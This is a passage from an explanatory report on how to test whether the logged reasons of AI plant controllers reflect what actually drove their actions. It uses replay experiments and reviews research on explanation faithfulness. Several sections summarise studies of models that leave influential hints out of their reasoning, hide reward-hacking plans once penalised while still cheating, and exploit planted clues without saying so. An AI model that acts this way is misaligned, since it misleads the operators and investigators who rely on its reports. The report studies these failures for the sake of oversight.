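| Cooling-water flow restored | 81.8, then 82.0 | 40 throughout | 7 | 3.4 to 13.7% |

The temperature rise cited in the log accounts for 1 percentage point (97 − 96), while the loss of cooling water, which was left out of it, accounts for 90 (97 − 7).

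The intervals show how far the true rates could plausibly be from the observed ones. They come from Wilson's formula, which works better than the usual textbook one when a share p is close to 0 or 100 percent:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the number of replays and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. Combining the intervals by Newcombe's method puts the temperature's effect between −5 and +7 points and the cooling water's between 81 and 94. The engineer can't rule out a small temperature effect, but temperature was clearly not the main cause. Narrowing the temperature result to about ±2 points would take roughly 650 replays of each version.

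The logged reason passes the historian check because the temperature did rise, but it fails the replay test because the controller would almost certainly have cut the feed without that rise. The historian contains only what happened that night, when the temperature rose and the cooling water fell together, so its data can't show which change led the controller to cut the feed.

The replays differ even though the stored settings tell the model to pick the most probable token at every step. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) explains that models on shared servers still vary because rounding errors depend on how the server groups requests. A local model running one request at a time with a fixed random seed replayed exactly, so 100 identical runs of such a model would reveal no more than one. On shared servers, the engineer should interleave runs of the three versions in random order, because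 the intervals assume independent runs and a busy hour might affect one version more than another.

The engineer also has to edit every copy of the fact. The controller's prompt contains the flow reading and an event-log entry recording that the flow fell to 30 m³/h. If the engineer changes only the reading back to 40, the controller may cut the feed because of the log entry, or because the reading and the entry don't match.

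Another version of this test removes evidence and checks whether the explanation changes. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), on screening for money laundering, treats a model's updating its rationale and citations after losing a critical piece of evidence as a sign of faithfulness. For a plant, this test is much weaker than checking whether the command changes, because a narrator model would also stop mentioning the temperature rise once it was removed from the data, whatever had caused the cut.

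### Finding what the text leaves out

The engineer found the 90-point effect only because they thought to restore the cooling water. With 40 inputs and a long prompt, the right edit may be hard to identify.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated the search for the causes of behaviour in language models generally. One AI model looks for unexpected behaviour in another and runs 5 to 15 experiments to find out what drives it. Each experiment edits the prompt and samples 30 new responses. In one case, a model misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigating model renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30.

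For their evaluation, the researchers counted an edit as changing the behaviour if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by 15 or less. They excluded edits that changed several things at once and behaviour that shifted with trivial rewording. A full investigation costs about $1 to $2, so a plant could afford one for every unusual action. But the investigator tests only the hypotheses it generates, and Karvonen and colleagues treat only the measured effects of the edits as ground truth, not its written conclusions.

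To score a whole log, a tester can compare influence with mention. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) sets influence I to 1 if an inserted factor changes the decision, and mention M to 1 if the explanation cites that factor. The score, which it credits to Siegel and colleagues, is the correlation between I and M over many cases. Suppose a plant tests 200 edits:

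| | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the action | 40 | 30 |
| Didn't change the action | 10 | 120 |

The correlation is

(40 × 120 − 30 × 10) / √(70 × 130 × 50 × 150) = 0.54

where 1 would be perfect and 0 would mean that mentions are unrelated to influence. The 30 unmentioned causes would worry an investigator most, but the score doesn't distinguish them from the 10 false mentions, so it's better to publish the whole table. A log that lists every reading each time would omit nothing. It wouldn't get a score either, because a correlation needs some variation in both quantities.

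### Editing the reasoning

If a model writes its reasoning before the command, a tester can change the reasoning and leave the inputs alone. In Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, the edits reverse a fact, negate a premise, flip the logic or swap cause and effect. The model then continues from the edited step, and the score is

φ = 1 − S(a, a*)

where S is the similarity between the original answer a and the new answer a*, from 0 to 1. A substantial edit that leaves the answer nearly unchanged counts as a violation.

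For the reactor, the tester could change "Flow down from 40 to 30" to "Flow steady at 40" and define similarity, S, as one minus the difference in feed divided by the original cut of 1.5 m³/h. If the model then sets the feed to 11.7 m³/h instead of 10.5, S is 1 − 1.2/1.5 = 0.2 and φ is 0.8. The sentence therefore had a large effect.

A low score is harder to interpret, because the prompt still gives the value as 30. The model may correct the contradiction in its next sentence and cut the feed as before. Khanzadeh observed such corrections and takes them as evidence that the reasoning doesn't constrain the answer. That seems too strong, because a model that rereads its inputs and corrects a planted mistake may be relying on its later reasoning, which is what we'd want in a controller. A fairer test would also edit the later steps to give 40 throughout, and have the model generate only the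 command.

Rerunning an agent can also make a step seem to matter when it didn't. Suppose an agent writes a diagnosis, then a plan, then a command. Rerunning it from the diagnosis produces a new plan as well as a new diagnosis. If the plan was decisive and varies from run to run, the diagnosis will seem to matter even if it didn't. Shah therefore reruns the agent from each step in turn and looks for the last step at which a fresh choice still clearly changes the outcome, which is where the agent commits itself.

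### Looking inside the model

Karvonen and colleagues tested three kinds of tools for reading a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. One kind answers questions about activations, another describes them in words, and the third breaks them down into labelled features. An AI predictor had to judge whether a given edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. None of the tools made the predictor more accurate than it was with the transcript alone.

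The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the factor and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The tool that produces descriptions gave an explicit causal statement for only 0.6 percent of the edits that mattered. Such a tool might report that the reactor's controller had represented both the temperature and the cooling water, but we'd expect that anyway, since both were in the controller's prompt.

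Altering activations is a stronger test. Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations*, built a system that recognises emotions and has one internal number for each facial muscle movement. They set one number at a time to zero and calculated two scores:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of cases in which removing a relevant movement shifts the result in the expected direction.
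- *Invariance* is the share of cases in which removing an irrelevant movement leaves the result within a set tolerance.

The test must measure both sensitivity and invariance, because a model that reacts to everything would score perfectly on sensitivity, and one that reacts to nothing would score perfectly on invariance.

The tester has to know in advance which factors should matter. Huynh and colleagues say that their scores measure agreement with a supplied causal structure and do not recover it. In a plant, that structure could be the reactor's heat balance. High scores would then show that the controller behaves as engineers think it should, but not that its log reports how it behaves. A general language model also has no single number for "cooling water", so the tester would first have to find which activations represent it, and changing them might disturb something else.

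### Why controllers are harder to test than chatbots

Stored data are enough to replay a single decision, but replaying the next hour requires a model of the plant, because a controller's actions change its later inputs. If the feed had stayed at 12.0 m³/h at 03:14:07, the readings at 03:15 would have been different, and the historian doesn't contain those readings. A question-answering model can be given the same question a hundred times because its answers don't change the question.

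Many sensors in a plant measure consequences of the same event, so changing only one reading can make it contradict the others. Suppose the tester restores the cooling-water flow to 40 m³/h, but the pump's power reading still shows that it has stopped. The controller may treat the flow meter as broken and cut the feed as a precaution. Because the feed is cut either way, the cooling water could then seem not to have mattered. The tester can change the flow and pump readings together, but then can't tell which one mattered.

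When either of two causes would have been enough alone, the tester has to remove both to detect them. If the feed cut needed both causes, removing them one at a time gives each full credit. Shah uses Shapley values to divide the credit, and checked the method on an artificial agent whose failure needed two mistakes. The true total was 0.91, and the method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two mistakes and almost nothing to an irrelevant step. In the reactor's replay, the controller cut the feed only 7 times when the cooling was restored and the temperature was still rising, so the rise alone was rarely enough and redundancy isn't a problem there.

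If a controller has memory, the cause of an action can be an earlier input, such as a warning from the previous shift that is still in a language model's prompt. Editing only the readings from 03:14 would miss that cause.

Finally, the controller may no longer be available. If the model ran on a supplier's servers and the supplier has withdrawn it, rerunning the stored prompt on its successor only shows how the successor behaves. The two models may produce the same action in the original situation but different actions once the cooling water is restored. Plants that depend on hosted models should probably replay important actions within days, well before an investigator would normally ask for a replay.

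### What a digital twin can supply

A plant has to keep its digital twin synchronized with its sensor readings. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Digital Twin for Dynamic Tray-Wise Modeling of Distillation Columns* (2026) describes the computation this requires at high sampling rates as the practical bottleneck for fast-changing chemical processes.

A digital twin can estimate what would have happened after a different action. In Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated plant, the twin projects the next 30 minutes with and without the proposed command. For the reactor, this could show that the temperature would have passed 90 °C if the feed had stayed at 12.0 m³/h. That would justify the cut but wouldn't show why the controller made it. To find the cause, the tester has to connect the controller to the twin and observe how the controller responds.

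A twin also keeps its readings physically consistent. If the tester prevents the simulated loss of cooling, the flow, pump power and temperature all stay normal. Even a controller that responded only to temperature would then not cut the feed, and the tester might wrongly conclude that it had responded to the cooling water. The tester still has to edit the readings one by one to find out which of the two the controller responded to.

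This test requires an accurate digital twin. Vyas and Mercangöz used an exact copy of their simulated plant, including its hidden state, but no real plant can be copied this way. In *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023) call a twin correct if its predictions have the same distribution as the real outcomes for any starting state and sequence of actions. They show that no amount of ordinary operating data can certify that a twin is correct without further assumptions.

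The main obstacle is unmeasured confounding, where something unrecorded affects both the action and the outcome. Suppose operators tend to cut the feed when they hear the cooling pump rattle, and a rattling pump usually loses flow soon afterwards. The data would show the reactor getting warmer after feed cuts. A twin fitted to those data might predict that cutting the feed heats the reactor, and the predictions of a twin with correct physics would seem not to match the plant data.

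Operating data can still show that a twin is wrong. Cornish and colleagues calculate limits within which the average outcome must lie, whatever the unrecorded factors were, and reject the twin if its average falls clearly outside them. A plant may be able to test the twin more strictly if it can make small set-point changes at random, or if some of its physics is nearly deterministic. Cornish and colleagues show that confounding disappears in that second case. But even a correct twin gives only the range of likely outcomes, not what the reactor would have done on the night in question.

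### When tests of faithfulness disagree

A tester who has reliable replays still has to decide what a reason claims. "Cooling-water flow down to 30 m³/h" could mean that the controller wouldn't have cut the feed without the lower flow, or that the lower flow was enough by itself. Three invented controllers show the difference:

| Controller | Original | Temperature rise removed | Flow restored | Did the cut depend on the flow? | Was the flow enough? |
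|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds mainly to flow | 97 | 96 | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| Responds to either | 97 | 96 | 95 | No | Yes |
| Responds only to both together | 97 | 6 | 7 | Yes | No |

The numbers show how many cuts occurred in 100 replays. The two readings of the claim agree for the reactor's controller, in the top row, but for the other controllers the same log entry passes one test and fails the other.

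Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give a general account of such conflicts. They write a faithfulness test as

Faith(e; x, s) = 𝒜 over ω ~ ν of [ℓ(ω; s)]

Here e is the explanation, x is the situation, and s is a score for how strongly the model supports the action, such as the share of replays with a cut. A test consists of three choices. The distribution ν determines which altered situations ω the tester compares with the original, the rule ℓ determines which response counts in the explanation's favour, and 𝒜 combines the results, usually by averaging. Testers may not use the model's responses to select the comparisons, which also seems a good rule for plants, because otherwise a supplier could try many edits and report only those that support its explanation.

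The researchers rewrite eight published measures in this form. Some require the explanation's numbers to match the observed changes in the score. Others require the score to move when the tester disturbs the cited factors, or to stay high when the tester keeps only those factors. They then construct a model with four inputs and a score of 20, and compare three explanations of it:

| Explanation | Inputs ranked highest | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
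|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Infidelity here is the average squared error in an explanation's predictions of how the score changes when one input is removed. Sufficiency is the drop in score when only the two highest-ranked inputs remain, and comprehensiveness is the drop when those two are removed. A different explanation ranks first on each measure. Explanation A predicts every single-input change perfectly, so its infidelity is zero, but it ranks last on sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

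Shanklin and colleagues argue that these measures share a basic idea, that an explanation should describe the model's behaviour accurately, but that this idea doesn't determine what a particular explanation claims. They look for that claim in the explanation's form, the rules that apply to it and its purpose. Their account covers explanations that score or select inputs, so before applying it to a free-text reason, someone has to decide which inputs the reason cites.

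Shanklin and colleagues' case study is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which has to state the principal reasons accurately. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with Shapley values, which divide the difference in score between the applicant and an approved reference profile among the model's inputs. Shanklin and colleagues think the reference should be close to the approval threshold, since the notice should tell applicants where they fell short. The bank's method allows this, but its published illustration uses a more favourable profile.

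They find the division harder to justify. In their example, a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 points each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payments and the enquiries. Correcting either omitted factor would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either listed one. If the record of credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

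Counting only what each correction would achieve is also incomplete. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open, and say that anyone who uses Shapley values here needs to explain why dividing joint effects among factors should determine what applicants are told.

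At a plant, the choice of test similarly depends on what someone needs to find out. An operator who wants to restore the feed needs to know which single repair would allow it, so the test should use normal operation as the comparison. An investigator needs to compare the situation with the readings just before the event, and to remove causes in pairs as well as one at a time in case one was hiding another. An auditor who suspects that a log leaves out causes should check many entries to see whether the factors that influenced the actions were mentioned. If a supplier claims that its explanations are "90 percent faithful", the buyer should ask which edits the supplier tried, what it compared them with, and how it combined the results.

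## What have tests of written reasons found?

Psychologists tested people's stated reasons decades before researchers used similar methods on language models. Both people and models often leave out an influence that would be hard to defend, such as an item's position on a table. They seem to give more accurate reasons when the factors are explicit and weighed deliberately. Most of this evidence comes from shoppers, students and question-answering programs, so applying it to a reactor takes some care.

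### Stockings and detergent

In 1977 the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described a survey in which 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and chose the best. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and when the interviewer suggested it, virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

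In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Learning the pair "ocean–moon" made them more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, the share of expected answers rose from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but they hardly ever gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box. These reasons may well have been true, just as the reactor's temperature did rise at 03:14, but they would have been equally true of students who hadn't seen the pair and were less likely to say "Tide".

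When the researchers asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably influenced them. These answers weren't much use either, because nobody reported an influence for some words, and for others far more people reported one than the pairs could have influenced. Asking a language model "Did the cooling water affect your decision?" has the same problem, because the question suggests an answer.

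People also reported being influenced by things that had no effect on them. In one study, 152 students read an extract from a John Updike novel, some with and some without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving they found the extract, yet 86 percent of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted almost the same effect. Both groups were probably relying on a general idea of what makes a story moving, which requires no insight into their own reactions. Similarly, a narrator model given only the historian's data can draw on a general idea of why controllers cut feed, and its explanation will often be one that the controller's engineers would have guessed.

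Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which people would be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. They acknowledged that some participants may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. A word pair could also have been necessary for an answer without being its most important cause, in which case liking the box was a fair reason to give. They concluded that whatever access people have to their mental processes wasn't enough for accurate answers a few seconds or minutes later. They didn't claim that people can never report those processes accurately.

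Critics thought even this went too far. According to a short summary on PhilArchive, Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in a 1978 reply that the statistical tests were inappropriate, that the argument couldn't be falsified and that it defined causality incorrectly. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, questioned whether position had caused the stocking choices. People may have examined the pairs from left to right and favoured the later ones, in which case position mattered only because it determined the order of inspection. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related philosophical objection, arguing that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection.

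The objection has some force for controllers too, since a log can correctly cite a faulty meter's reading without mentioning the fault. But the order of readings in the prompt is a different case. Suppose a language-model controller cuts the feed when the cooling-water reading comes last and leaves it alone when the same reading comes first. An engineer needs to know that order affects the decision, whatever we call its role, and a log entry that mentions only the cooling water won't show this.

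### A hundred choices between homes

More recent work gives a more favorable view of people's ability to explain their choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had participants make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. Each option had nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, participants reported how much weight they had given each attribute and what method they had used to combine them. The researchers then estimated the weights and the method from the choices and compared them with the reports.

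| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and estimated weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used only one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| People who identified their method correctly (chance is 17%) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

The researchers also showed other people a participant's choices and paid them for accurate estimates of the weights. These observers' average correlations were 0.17 lower than the participants' for homes and 0.25 lower for films. The participants therefore seem to have known something they couldn't have inferred from their choices alone. They also did better than a sample of 147 decision scientists had expected, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for homes.

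Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits that Morris and colleagues measured predicted it, including how much insight people thought they had, so a plant can't identify its most reliable log writers by asking how sure they are of their reasons.

These results are compatible with the stocking study because the tasks were so different. The participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose. They made the same kind of choice repeatedly, all nine attributes were on the screen, and none was embarrassing to admit. A control-room operator who regularly adjusts a feed based on a few displayed readings is in a similar situation, and might report those readings' influence quite well. But nobody asked the participants about influences other than the nine attributes, such as which option came first.

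### Hints that models left out

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues ran a test similar to the stocking study on two language models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, they rearranged the multiple-choice examples in the prompt so that the correct answer was always "(A)". In another, they added a remark suggesting a particular answer. Across 13 reasoning tasks, these changes reduced accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. The models wrote step-by-step arguments for the wrong answers, and of 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, only one mentioned the bias.

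Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested that year whether models' answers depended on their written reasoning by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or replacing it with filler. The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60 percent of the time on a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10 percent of the time on three of the eight tasks, including easy science questions. On most tasks, larger models depended less on it.

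In 2025, Anthropic tested two models trained to reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Each model answered the same questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When the hint changed the model's answer to the one it suggested, Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 percent of cases and DeepSeek's in 39 percent. In a separate experiment, training rewarded models for giving wrong answers that planted clues pointed to. The models learned to use the clues more than 99 percent of the time, but in five of six test environments they mentioned the clues in under 2 percent of cases.

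All of these models have since been replaced, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest. They also measure only whether the text mentions one planted hint. Reasoning that omits the hint can still contain other steps that affected the answer.

Many kinds of text in a plant could act as a hint. Suppose the reactor controller's prompt includes a note from the previous shift, "we'd run this at 10.5 tonight". The model follows the note but justifies the cut with an argument about cooling water and doesn't mention the note. Even if the argument is sound and the cut harmless, an investigator would want to know that notes in the shift log can influence the controller, particularly if someone later writes a bad one.

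### Project Ariadne

Khanzadeh's Project Ariadne, described in the previous section, produced some of the most pessimistic recent results. The reported experiments tested an agent based on GPT-4o on questions from three subject areas. In each case, the software reversed the logic of the agent's first reasoning step and the agent continued from there. A second model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then judged how similar the new answer was to the original. The faithfulness score is one minus this similarity.

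| Questions | Average faithfulness score | Answers counted as unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.329 | 20% |

In one example, the software made the agent start from the premise that humans don't cause climate change. The agent still gave nearly the same answer, with a similarity of 0.97. Khanzadeh concludes that the reasoning is after-the-fact justification and that the model's existing knowledge determines the answer.

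These figures are hard to rely on because the paper reports its sample inconsistently. It describes a dataset of 500 questions, but its discussion and conclusion refer to 30 audited traces with an overall rate of 76.7 percent. The rates in the table can't come from those 30 traces, because a rate of 92 percent requires at least 12 traces and one of 96 percent at least 23, which makes 35 even without the mathematics traces. The abstract also refers to "state-of-the-art models", but the paper describes experiments with only the GPT-4o agent.

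The similarity measure is another weak point. Two essays on climate change can be very similar even if a few important sentences differ, and the paper doesn't state how similar two answers had to be to count as unchanged. In mathematics, the average similarity was 0.671 but only a fifth of answers counted as unchanged, so the judge must have rated many answers as partly similar. It isn't clear what that means when the answer is a number. The paper also reports no reruns of unedited reasoning, which would have shown how much the answers vary without edits.

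Even with better measurements, the test would show less than Khanzadeh claims, because the agent can correct a planted error in its later steps. The results are decent evidence that a false first sentence seldom misleads a model about familiar facts, but they don't show whether the original sentence was a false account of how the model reached its answer.

### Speaking up or staying silent

A controller leaves things as they are most of the time, and an investigator may need to know why it did nothing. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied a similar decision, in which an assistant following a group conversation has to decide at each point whether to speak or stay silent. The assistant should speak at about 13 percent of the points in the dataset, for instance to correct a factual error.

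The researchers used Qwen3-8B, a small model that can answer with or without written reasoning. They also trained a version to make the decision directly. The table reports macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on speaking and on staying silent. A perfect score is 1.

| Version | Score | Spoke when it should have been silent | Was silent when it should have spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no reasoning | 0.096 | 98.9% | 2.6% |
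| Original model, with reasoning | 0.536 | 23.2% | 57.9% |
| Trained to decide directly, no reasoning | 0.620 | 27.6% | 7.9% |
| Trained to decide directly, but made to reason | 0.367 | 62.4% | 23.7% |

Without reasoning, the original model spoke at nearly every opportunity, so it needed to reason to make useful decisions. The directly trained version made the best decisions but produced no reasoning to inspect, and making it reason ruined its performance. Mendi and Bent call this a trade-off between capability and auditability. The percentages in the last column are rough, because they are all multiples of 1/38 and so probably depend on only 38 opportunities to speak.

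To find out when the model reached its decision, the researchers used probes, small classifiers that predict the decision from the model's internal activations. A probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random "speak" case above a random "silent" case, so 0.5 is chance. Before the reasoning began, the probe scored 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 that a simple program got from the conversation's words alone. The score stayed near that level until three-quarters of the way through the reasoning and reached 0.976 at the end. For the directly trained version, the score was already 0.997 before the model wrote anything.

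This suggests that the original model wasn't writing reasons for a decision it had already made. The evidence is weaker for complete conversations, where the researchers found a modest early signal of the decision. The high score at the end is also hard to interpret, because by then the model may have written something like "I should stay silent", and the probe could be detecting that statement.

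The same caution matters even more for the reasons. The dataset labels each situation with one of five types, such as factual correction or supplying data. Mendi and Bent had GPT-5 identify the type stated in the model's reasoning and compared it with the label:

| Training | Stated reason matches the label |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.378 |
| Reward for correct decisions | 0.425 |
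| Reward for correct decisions, with a bonus if they depended on the reasoning | 0.474 |

The label describes the conversation, not what the model used to decide, so this does not show that faithfulness improved. The labels are also unreliable. Two people who independently classified 120 samples of the model's reasoning agreed on only 38 percent of them (Cohen's κ was 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers warn that small differences between the three versions are within the noise.

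When the original model's stated reason differed from the label, the probe's results depended on where the researchers placed it. After the reasoning, its prediction matched the stated reason in 40.4 percent of cases and the label in 20.2 percent. Before the reasoning, it matched the stated reason in 25.8 percent and the label in 34.8 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

If a probe finds the reason in the model's activations before the model has written its reasoning, the model must have represented that reason independently of the text. After the reasoning, the activations also carry information about the text, so a probe that finds the stated reason may only be detecting what the model wrote. A supplier who claims to have "confirmed the logged reason in the model's internal state" should therefore say when they ran the probe.

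A reason that wasn't detectable beforehand can still be true. The model may have worked it out while writing and then acted on it, which is what we would hope for from reasoning. To check whether the text had any influence, Mendi and Bent changed it and recorded whether the decision changed too. Cutting the reasoning in half changed 27.7 percent of decisions, while replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3 percent. The first half of the real reasoning thus preserved 12.6 percentage points more of the decisions than filler did, a modest but statistically reliable effect of what the text said. Much of the rest of the change came from disturbing the format the model was used to.

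### True explanations of the wrong thing

In the studies so far, the models mostly produced answers or a single yes-or-no decision. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had a language model adjust technical systems. In one task, it chose compiler settings to make a program run faster, and in the other, it chose settings for training a neural network. Each time, it stated a hypothesis about what was going on, changed the settings and received new measurements.

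| Task | Actions that improved the result | Explanations that matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler settings | 72% | 41% |
| Neural-network training | 60% | 90% |

With the compiler, the model often made useful changes for reasons that turned out to be wrong. On one program, it proposed a change to reduce cache misses, which occur when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran up to 1.3 percent faster, but the miss rate stayed at about 22.2 percent. With the neural network, the model often diagnosed the problem correctly but failed to fix it. It once recognised that one of its changes was causing instability and limited the size of the updates, but the error on test data rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

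Chacón Sartori attributes the contrast to how much the model can observe. A compiler's measurements are indirect, so the model has to rely on rules of thumb that often work for unknown reasons. Neural-network training provides direct measurements of what is going wrong, but these don't determine the remedy. Chacón Sartori acknowledges that the two tasks also differ in other ways, including the number of available settings and the amount of established advice. The explanation is plausible, but a comparison of two tasks isn't enough to establish it.

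A flow meter measures a plant's cooling water fairly directly, but a reactor with few instruments may improve after an adjustment without anyone knowing why. The reactor's operator shouldn't take that improvement as confirmation of the logged reason.

This experiment tested whether the explanations were true of the compiler or the network, not whether they gave the actual reasons for the model's choices. The model may well have chosen its compiler settings because it predicted fewer cache misses. If so, its explanation correctly described its decision, even though the prediction was wrong. The reactor's log entry has the opposite fault, since the temperature really was rising but had almost no effect on the controller in the replay test. Checking logged reasons only against later measurements would reject the compiler explanation and accept the reactor entry.

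### When the model needs its reasoning

The results are more encouraging for tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compared three small models' accuracy with and without reasoning. Three of their datasets show the pattern:

| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
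| Common sense | 71% to 69% | 71% to 74% | 62% to 77% |
| Everyday physical tasks | 80% to 80% | 72% to 76% | 67% to 71% |
| Algebra | 22% to 34% | 29% to 48% | 24% to 53% |

The first figure in each cell is accuracy without reasoning and the second is accuracy with it. Reasoning helped every model with algebra but helped less consistently elsewhere.

Wan and colleagues also measured how strongly a model favoured an answer before reasoning. In their detailed analysis of Mistral on common-sense questions, when the model was confident in its initial answer, it wrote less, was more likely to end with that answer, and gave fewer arguments against the alternatives. They compare this to confirmation bias in people. A short, confident reason may therefore reflect what the model already favoured more than how it weighed the options.

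Project Ariadne's results fit this pattern despite their flaws, since edits to the reasoning mattered most in mathematics, and so does Lanham's finding about algebra. The shared explanation may be that a model doing a long calculation has to store intermediate results, and the text it writes is a convenient place for them. Changing a number there then changes what the model has to work with.

Yet a model can need its written reasoning to reach an answer and still leave out something that influenced it. A controller might have to write down a heat balance to arrive at 10.5 m³/h, but have started the calculation because of a remark in the shift log that it does not mention. An investigator could trust the arithmetic to show how the controller reached 10.5, but would have to look elsewhere for what prompted the cut.

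### What models can report about themselves

A model could also report its reasons accurately if it had some access to its own processes. Felix Binder, Owain Evans and colleagues tested this in 2024 by comparing a model with an outside observer, as the rental study did with human observers. They trained Llama 3 70B to predict its own answers to hypothetical questions, and trained GPT-4o on records of Llama's behaviour to make the same predictions. Llama was right 48.5 percent of the time and GPT-4o 31.8 percent, even though GPT-4o was generally more capable. The advantage disappeared on more complex tasks.

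Dillon Plunkett, Adam Morris and colleagues adapted the weights experiment to GPT-4o in 2025. They trained the model to make choices about flats, loans and holidays according to randomly generated preferences, without stating the preferences in words. When they asked the model about the weights, its reports correlated with the real weights at roughly 0.5. Training it on examples of accurate reports raised the correlation to about 0.75, and the improvement carried over to kinds of decision not covered by those examples.

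In a more direct test that year, Anthropic researchers inserted the activation pattern for a concept into a running model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. That rate is well above zero, but much too low for an accident investigation to rely on.

Explanations can also be useful without being complete. In the 2023 simulatability study by Chen and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, predictions based on a model's explanations were often wrong, and more convincing explanations didn't lead to better predictions. A 2026 study of 18 newer models by Harry Mayne and colleagues had more positive results. Explanations closed 11 to 37 percent of the gap between a reader's predictions and perfect ones, and a model's own explanations helped more than those written by another model.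 Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were seriously misleading.

This is a modest argument for letting a plant's language-model controller explain itself instead of adding a narrator model. It is only modest because a narrator given replay test results would have better evidence than either the controller or a narrator without those results.

### Training the text

Plants and suppliers will want to train their models to write better reasons. Success depends on what they compare the text with. In Plunkett's experiment, the researchers knew the true weights, so they could reward the model for reporting them. Most other rewards rely on less direct evidence of the model's actual reasons.

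In 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that a reasoning model cheated on programming tasks, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem, and often wrote down its plan to do so. When they penalised such plans in its reasoning, the model learned to leave them out but kept cheating, so its reasoning looked better but was less useful for detecting cheating.

Mendi and Bent tried a training bonus for correct decisions that changed when the software cut the reasoning short, but it brought no clear benefit. They measured how much the content of the reasoning mattered compared with filler. The result was 12.6 percentage points for the original model, 8.0, 11.0 and 6.3 points for three training runs with the bonus, and 4.6, −7.0 and 11.0 points for three without it. Repeating the same training made more difference than changing the reward. The researchers suspect that the model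 could earn the bonus by relying on some reasoning being present, whatever it said.

In a plant, the pressure could come from ordinary quality control if operators rate log entries and the supplier uses the ratings to train the next version. An entry such as "feed cut because pump 4's power dipped" would get a low rating, because pump 4 has nothing to do with the reactor. The supplier hopes the model will learn to ignore pump 4 when it makes decisions, but the model may only learn to leave pump 4 out of the log. The Stuttgart team used reference reasons to teach models what an engineer would write, which carries a similar risk.

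A safer approach would be to use replay to find which inputs affected an action, then train the model to report those inputs. The supplier should also keep some actions out of training and use them for testing, because good results on tests used in training are weak evidence that the model's reports are accurate.

### From chatbots to feed cuts

None of these experiments used an industrial controller, so the rates above can't be read as error rates for a plant's log, though the differences between tasks suggest what to expect from one. The industrial studies covered earlier mostly assessed whether explanations were plausible or agreed with the readings, which is roughly what "faithfulness" meant in the studies that used the word.

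A one-line log entry has room for only one or two factors, so it will omit influences even if the model has represented them all correctly. If such entries were tested with Anthropic's hints, few would probably mention the hint, partly because of the length limit. A fairer test would be to ask for the most important cause and check whether it ranks first in replays. "Reactor temperature rising" would still fail that test, because the loss of cooling water ranked far higher in the replays.

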